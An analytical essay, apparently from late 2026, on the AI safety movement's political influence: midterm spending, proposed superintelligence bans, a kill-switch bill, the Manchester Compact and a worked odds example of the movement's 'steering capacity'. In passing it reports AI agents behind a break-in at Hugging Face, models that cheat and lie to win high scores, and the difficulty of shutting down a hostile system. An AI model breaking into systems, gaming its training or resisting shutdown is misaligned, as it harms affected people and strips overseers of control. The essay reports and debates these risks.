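The accusation looks weak against companies that released new models within days of one another. But even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing dates or training runs with competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* reported that most of the competition experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

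President Trump refused to support a slowdown, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the alarm, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Trump in a phone call that companies could choose their own pace. On 29 September Trump and six executives, including Amodei, Brockman and Huang, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord as voluntary. The accord commits companies to outside audits of their safeguards but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

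The Chinese government's support would matter almost as much as Trump's. The Global Times, a state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. It had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China. The two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step that requires neither to slow down.

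Congress could act without the president only by overriding his veto. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours, expects the Democrats to have at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even with every Democrat's vote, a bill would need up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks rules on whistleblowers or stolen models could get that many votes, but rules strict enough to slow the race would not.

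### What changed politicians' minds

Americans disliked AI well before July. In April, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cited an NBC News poll in which AI had a worse net rating than Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which carries out deportations. Yet a March protest in San Francisco against the AI race drew a couple of hundred people at most. On 10 July, six days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* cited an analysis finding that only 0.7% of Democratic fundraising emails were substantively about AI. When Democrats did discuss AI, they mostly talked about money and corruption.

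The break-in and Coxon's resignation made politicians pay attention. Wiblin thinks they did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. The pollster David Shor reported that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in the week after Coxon's post as in the whole previous year. In Shor's data, which Mowshowitz quotes, 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

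Advocates had already reached some politicians. Representative Greg Casar of Texas became convinced of the danger by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Representative Don Beyer endorsed a public statement on the dangers of superintelligence in October 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. On 3 September 2026, state legislators who had already sponsored AI safety laws called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, so they had probably begun drafting it earlier.

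Most members of Congress had more to learn. Soares had arranged to meet one representative after Coxon resigned, and about six came in during the meeting. They asked how much time was left and what they should do, and seemed to Soares to be asking for the first time. Daniel Kokotajlo and the heads of METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models, were three of the five witnesses at a Senate hearing on rogue AI. One viewer, who already shared the movement's concerns, was impressed by how well the senators understood terms such as misalignment.

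The movement could not have drawn this much attention by campaigning, as its spring protest showed, but it strongly influenced how people interpreted the events. Without the movement, newspapers and senators would probably have treated the break-in mainly as a case of bad security at OpenAI, and asked for fines and better passwords. Because the movement had spent years warning about AI that escapes control, it had witnesses, a popular book and draft laws ready when a real case occurred. It also contributed to one of the events, since Kokotajlo had advised Coxon before he resigned.

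### Data centres and the midterms

In the November elections, voters in ten states decided local questions about data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI. They restricted or rejected data centres in 44 of the 45 cases with complete counts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. These results are limited evidence of national opinion. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only required approval or changed zoning rules.

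The campaigns had concentrated on noise, electricity bills and harm to the environment, so a vote against a data centre did not necessarily reflect concern about human extinction. People who do fear extinction may also think local bans useless. The Center for AI Safety, which shares that fear, noted that developers would build elsewhere and that better methods can make AI more capable without new data centres.

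Polls are better evidence of attitudes to AI itself. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good. In another survey, 56% said that AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran. Neither result separates fear of catastrophe from fear of unemployment or of harm to children.

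Public First, a political fund allied with the movement that supports stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won, including Scott Wiener. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many of those 41 were in safe seats, so the success rates are weak evidence of which cause was more popular. In the clearest contest between the two funds, a Democratic primary in New York, Alex Bores lost after Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him.

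Much of the money on both sides came from people who also say they want to slow AI development. Anthropic gave Public First $40 million this year. Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's November proposal, is a main funder of Leading the Future, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. He may have changed his mind in the autumn, and if so, his political giving over the next two years should show it.

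### A proposed ban and a proposed compact

On 3 September, the day OpenAI launched Astra, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that could exceed human cognitive abilities, and it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. A company that broke the ban could lose its right to exist, and individual developers could go to prison for 20 years. Semafor called the bill largely symbolic.

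The House could not consider the bill that autumn because Speaker Mike Johnson sent members home to campaign, despite an appeal from more than 100 Democrats. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for that Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). That would bring Casar closer to Amodei, who wants a speed limit on the same activity.

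On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The prime minister's office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, the beneficial use of AI, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could reach the two governments that matter most, but Burnham will need the consent of an American president who opposes binding rules.

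Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before the British AI law that a parliamentary committee had asked for in September (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

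## Whether past influence predicts the power to steer stronger AI

Wiblin thinks companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027. If they do, the AI safety movement will want them to accept measures far more burdensome than filters and published reports, such as long delays. The movement's past successes help predict whether it can achieve this only if they required some steering capacity, which is the ability to change how people build and use powerful AI even when powerful companies or governments would lose from the change.

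### What the movement could use in a crisis

Influence can accumulate. In 2015 the movement had a few dozen researchers and no regulator to persuade. It can now build on testing institutes, an EU office with legal powers and several state laws.

People who share the movement's concerns also hold useful positions. Paul Christiano, formerly of the US testing institute, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, according to the introduction to his recent lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Scott Wiener will join the House of Representatives in January, as will Manny Rutinel, who wrote a broad AI law in Colorado.

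Draft laws exist too. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) lists five federal safety bills and drafts, most of them modest, as well as the proposed ban on superintelligence. Advocacy groups have written more ambitious texts, including a treaty. Such drafts may be useless for years and then suddenly matter. Wiblin expects that another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face break-in could make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act, and he advises some people to draft good legislation in the meantime. The typical legislator in that debate would know much less about AI than those involved now, and voters would want a simple message. Ethanelasky compares the situation to the Patriot Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001.

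Events in the summer of 2026 partly support this argument, because the movement had witnesses and proposals ready when senators wanted them. But other people also prepare for crises. After Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House that spring, Trump relied mainly on security agencies and the Treasury, not on the institute the movement had helped to staff.

### From cheap changes to costly ones

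Most of the changes that lasted required little sacrifice from those who agreed to them. Companies kept RLHF because customers liked the results. California's governor signed SB 53 after vetoing the more demanding SB 1047.

The pattern fits Holden Karnofsky's observation that officials are more willing to require what developers already do, because they are wary of slowing the industry down. It also suggests that the movement can persuade one company to adopt a safeguard, wait for the company to show that its business survives, and then ask legislators to require the same of everyone. California, for example, passed a law requiring safety frameworks two years after Anthropic adopted its first safety policy.

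But this approach can't work for a safeguard that no company will adopt voluntarily. It favours measures that place little burden on companies, so the movement could keep winning for years without getting closer to the more demanding ones. Karnofsky thinks the officials' attitude could change, but he does not claim that a series of undemanding requirements would change it.

Stronger AI may need demanding safeguards. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. To protect a model from a foreign intelligence service, a company might have to keep its research secret from most of its own staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing AI far more capable than people until developers can build it safely, which might take decades.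 It includes a draft treaty and, because no government is about to sign the full version, a series of smaller steps towards it. Of these measures, only delay has much precedent in the industry, and the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks.

### Why Karnofsky thinks a lone pause would fail

Karnofsky thinks that if a company stopped on its own to set an example, the move would probably backfire in today's politics. Some competitors are not far behind the leaders, and he expects them to treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

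The company would also struggle to justify pausing if it could show neither that its model was safe nor that it was dangerous, as happened to Anthropic with biological weapons. Karnofsky expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone". If a company stopped there, outsiders would think it was exaggerating the danger, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leading company can most credibly propose an end to the race, whereas one that has dropped out has little to bargain with. He thinks a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, but he cannot define them well enough to commit to one in advance.

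In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more pessimistic starting point. He would prefer a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If that proves impossible, he wants the leading safety-minded companies to stop together for as long as their lead over the nearest careless rival lasts, and to use that time for alignment research with the most advanced models they can safely use. A company that had already stopped alone would have no lead left to use this way. The backup plan also needs safety staff inside the leading companies, which is an argument against Yoshua Bengio's advice that they should resign.

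Geoffrey Irving, formerly the British institute's chief scientist, thinks an agreement is less far-fetched than it sounds. In an interview that Reed published, he said the consent of fewer than ten people would probably be enough to slow the race. They would include the heads of the AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and possibly some people in China. He complained that the chief executives are interested only in steps that others take too.

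The events of 2026 weaken Karnofsky's argument as it applies to short pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic were still among the leading AI companies that autumn, despite their partial pauses. But they had paused at about the same time, and a company that stopped all its training for a year while its rivals continued would be in a very different position.

### An example with invented numbers

How much should the movement's successes change anyone's mind about its steering capacity? Suppose an observer starts at even odds that this capacity is strong. Cheap gains, such as published safety policies, have a probability of 0.9 if it is strong and 0.7 if it is weak, because companies have their own reasons to accept them. A costly gain, such as a year's delay, has a probability of 0.3 if it is strong and 0.03 if it is weak. All these numbers are invented. The observer updates the odds with each piece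 of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if capacity is strong / probability if it is weak)

| What the observer has seen | Odds of strong capacity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 50% |
| Cheap gains | 1 × 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 | 56% |
| Cheap gains but no costly gain | 1.29 × 0.7 / 0.97 = 0.93 | 48% |
| Cheap gains and a costly gain | 1.29 × 0.3 / 0.03 = 12.9 | 93% |

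Winning changes that require little sacrifice barely affects the estimate of the movement's power, because those changes would probably have happened anyway. A single failure to win a change that requires a major sacrifice also affects it only a little, since even a strong movement would usually fail. Winning one such change would affect the estimate far more than either.

The last two rows assume that, once the observer knows whether capacity is strong or weak, seeing easy gains makes a hard gain neither more nor less likely. Karnofsky's method suggests otherwise, because easy gains may prepare the way for hard ones. If hard gains could happen only after easy ones, with the same overall probabilities, the last two figures would become 47% and 91%, so the assumption makes little difference here.

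The unheeded pause letter of 2023, the veto of SB 1047 and Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause all had a common cause, the fear of falling behind competitors. Together they are therefore weaker evidence than three independent failures, which would lower the estimate to 33%.

The pauses of 2026 are harder to classify. If they count as a gain that required companies to sacrifice something, the estimate is 93%. A sceptic who thinks a few weeks of partial delay are too little to count would stay at 48%. An intermediate position allows for the effect of the Hugging Face break-in. Suppose that after such an accident, pauses like these had a probability of 0.6 with a strong movement and 0.4 with a weak one. The estimate would then rise from 56% to 66%. This seems the fairest treatment, because the accident and the movement's ideas probably both contributed to the pauses. The chief executives'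 later proposals to limit the pace of development should count as gains that required no sacrifice until a company loses time because of them.

### Money from share sales

The movement may soon have far more money. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values Anthropic's charitable commitments at about $144 billion, based on the share price of 23 November. That total covers a company fund, shares that employees have pledged, and the company's matching gifts. It leaves out the founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares, a promise the listing documents describe as voluntary and revocable. If 1% of the $144 billion went to AI safety, that would be more than Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the field in 2026.

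Much of the money will go elsewhere, and little of it will arrive soon. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for most of theirs. Employees can also put shares into charitable accounts that have no deadline for passing the money on. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by KSL, thinks the sense of peril around AI should make these donors act faster than earlier ones, though few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. If Wiblin is right about 2027, much of the money could arrive after the decisions it was meant to influence.

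The money also creates a conflict of interest, because a long pause in AI development would probably lower Anthropic's share price and with it the value of the donations. Donors may sincerely want a pause anyway, but a movement funded by Anthropic shares will find it harder to convince outsiders that it would put safety before the company.

Washington has few groups ready to spend the money well. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that a handful of organisations dominate AI safety advocacy there, and that all of them are betting that public concern will keep growing. They therefore reject early compromises, and they have allied with unions, child-safety campaigners and populists to defend state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Representative Lori Trahan for co-writing the draft Great American AI Act, one of which ended with images of a candlelight vigil for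 dead children. Leicht, who liked the draft, worries that politicians with new ideas about safety will now keep them to themselves, and that spending more money in the same way would provoke a backlash.

Employee objections, as well as money, can put pressure on opponents. NDTV Profit reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, the fund that wants lighter rules, after many OpenAI employees objected to its campaign against Alex Bores. Their objections cost the fund more than Public First had spent on Bores.

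### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. They will have 56 senators, so they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Wiblin thinks this is probably possible for an AI bill. Republican senators Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have already pushed for action.

The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes proposals for federal safety standards, continuous outside evaluation and compulsory incident reports, but no consensus on which to pass or whether to override state laws. The most significant proposal may be a power to block the release of unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in court. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a hostile account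 citing Reuters, reports that the Republicans John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Ted Cruz were already negotiating over this with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar before the election. Such a law could cost companies a great deal, so its passage would be much better evidence that the movement can steer stronger AI than another disclosure rule would be. However, Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026) reports that in September the Senate blocked a narrower bill by Kennedy that would have required developers to install an emergency shutdown.

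Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Afterwards he said he was "certainly open to working" with Democrats who had good ideas, according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). Bernie Sanders told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that Trump might be persuaded because he "changes his mind every day". Trump did cancel and then sign an order on AI testing within days, which gives Sanders's view some support. But if an agreement depends on Trump's mood, he could abandon it just as quickly.

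Wiblin suggests four ways for Congress to work around the veto:

- Pass measures that might be popular enough to override it, such as a duty to report incidents to Congress.
- Add AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill.
- Reject nominees for AI-related posts whose views are far from the Senate's.
- Make company staff answer questions under oath about their models, their computing power and any safety tests they have not published.

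These would mostly produce easy gains, though testimony could uncover evidence that supports stronger measures. Wiblin doubts they would be enough, because he wants Congress to slow the AI race while models are still around human level.

The veto also influences what legislators propose. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the veto as a reason to pass only light rules. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats might build on the White House's legislative framework from March, which covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. Such a compromise could pass with large majorities without addressing the movement's main concern.

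### If AI becomes a partisan issue

The public is less divided than Congress. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

The campaign may have begun to change that. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe Democrats who won by attacking technology billionaires and now want to use their new power against them. Much of the industry's money had gone to Republicans. Sacks predicted after the election that Democrats would create a federal AI department and use it for surveillance and censorship. If Republican voters come to see safety testing as a Democratic plan to censor them, it will be hard to find four Republican senators to support it, and almost impossible to find the eleven needed to override a veto.

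The movement has few natural defenders in such a fight. Transformer reports that a former Biden official told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as almost as left-wing as Senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil". The same article says someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in April. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about AI's threat to humanity and posted in an online group run by the campaigners PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack, but another like it could help opponents dismiss the whole movement as dangerous.

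### Competition with China

Trump told technology executives in September that the AI race would have a winner and a loser, and that he wanted to stay ahead of China. Competition with China is the most common argument against any American slowdown. To answer it, a treaty would need to let each country check that the other had stopped.

Rivalry with China could also help the movement win an expensive safeguard against the theft of AI models. Wiblin thinks the Chinese government may already be stealing models from American companies, and that Congress could require companies to prevent this before they train more powerful ones. Senators with no interest in superintelligence would have a reason to vote for such a law. It would restore something close to the commitment to guard against state-backed theft that Anthropic gave up in February 2026, and it could delay training considerably. Wiblin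 also argues that stricter controls on chip exports would strengthen America's position in treaty negotiations. But the controls might just as easily confirm China's suspicion that America wants a slowdown to stay ahead.

### Knowing which measure would work

RLHF spread easily because it worked well enough and companies wanted it. There is no agreed method for steering AI systems more capable than people, so even a movement that could get any law it wanted would have to decide what to ask for.

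Researchers at the leading companies are themselves worried about aligning stronger AI. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he thought most current models were pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*). Christiano warns that models trained to get high scores increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that punishing a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

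They also disagree about the goal. Some people expect humanity to hand over many decisions to AI systems with good values, while others, including the alignment researcher Jan Leike, reject that idea. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that most company leaders dislike handing over control but have no better solution. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the standards expected of nuclear reactors. He does not expect them to do so without regulation.

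Political power therefore doesn't always come with technical knowledge. The "kill switch" is one of the most popular ideas in Congress, and it may pass. Bill Gates told NBC News that the debate shows how little some people understand the technology, because AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown. He would rather require monitoring. Christiano thinks that shutting down a hostile system would be harder than it sounds. If both are right, today's models don't need a kill switch and it would be unreliable on models that might, so Congress could pass the idea almost unanimously and reduce the risk very little.

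The details of a law can also defeat its purpose. Several proposals would create licensed outside evaluators. According to ethanelasky, people involved in drafting at least one have discussed requiring evaluators to be for-profit, to refuse money from funders with ties to AI companies, or to wait before hiring former employees of those companies. The last two rules would protect evaluators' independence, but they could also exclude experienced testers such as METR and Apollo Research.

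Slowing AI development appeals to people who disagree about the technical problem because it gives them time to solve it. They would still have to decide what to limit and by how much. The computer scientist Boaz Barak believes people can stay in control of AI if monitoring and alignment improve as fast as its abilities do, which would require a cap on the rate of progress. According to Mowshowitz, Barak does not know a good way to set that cap.
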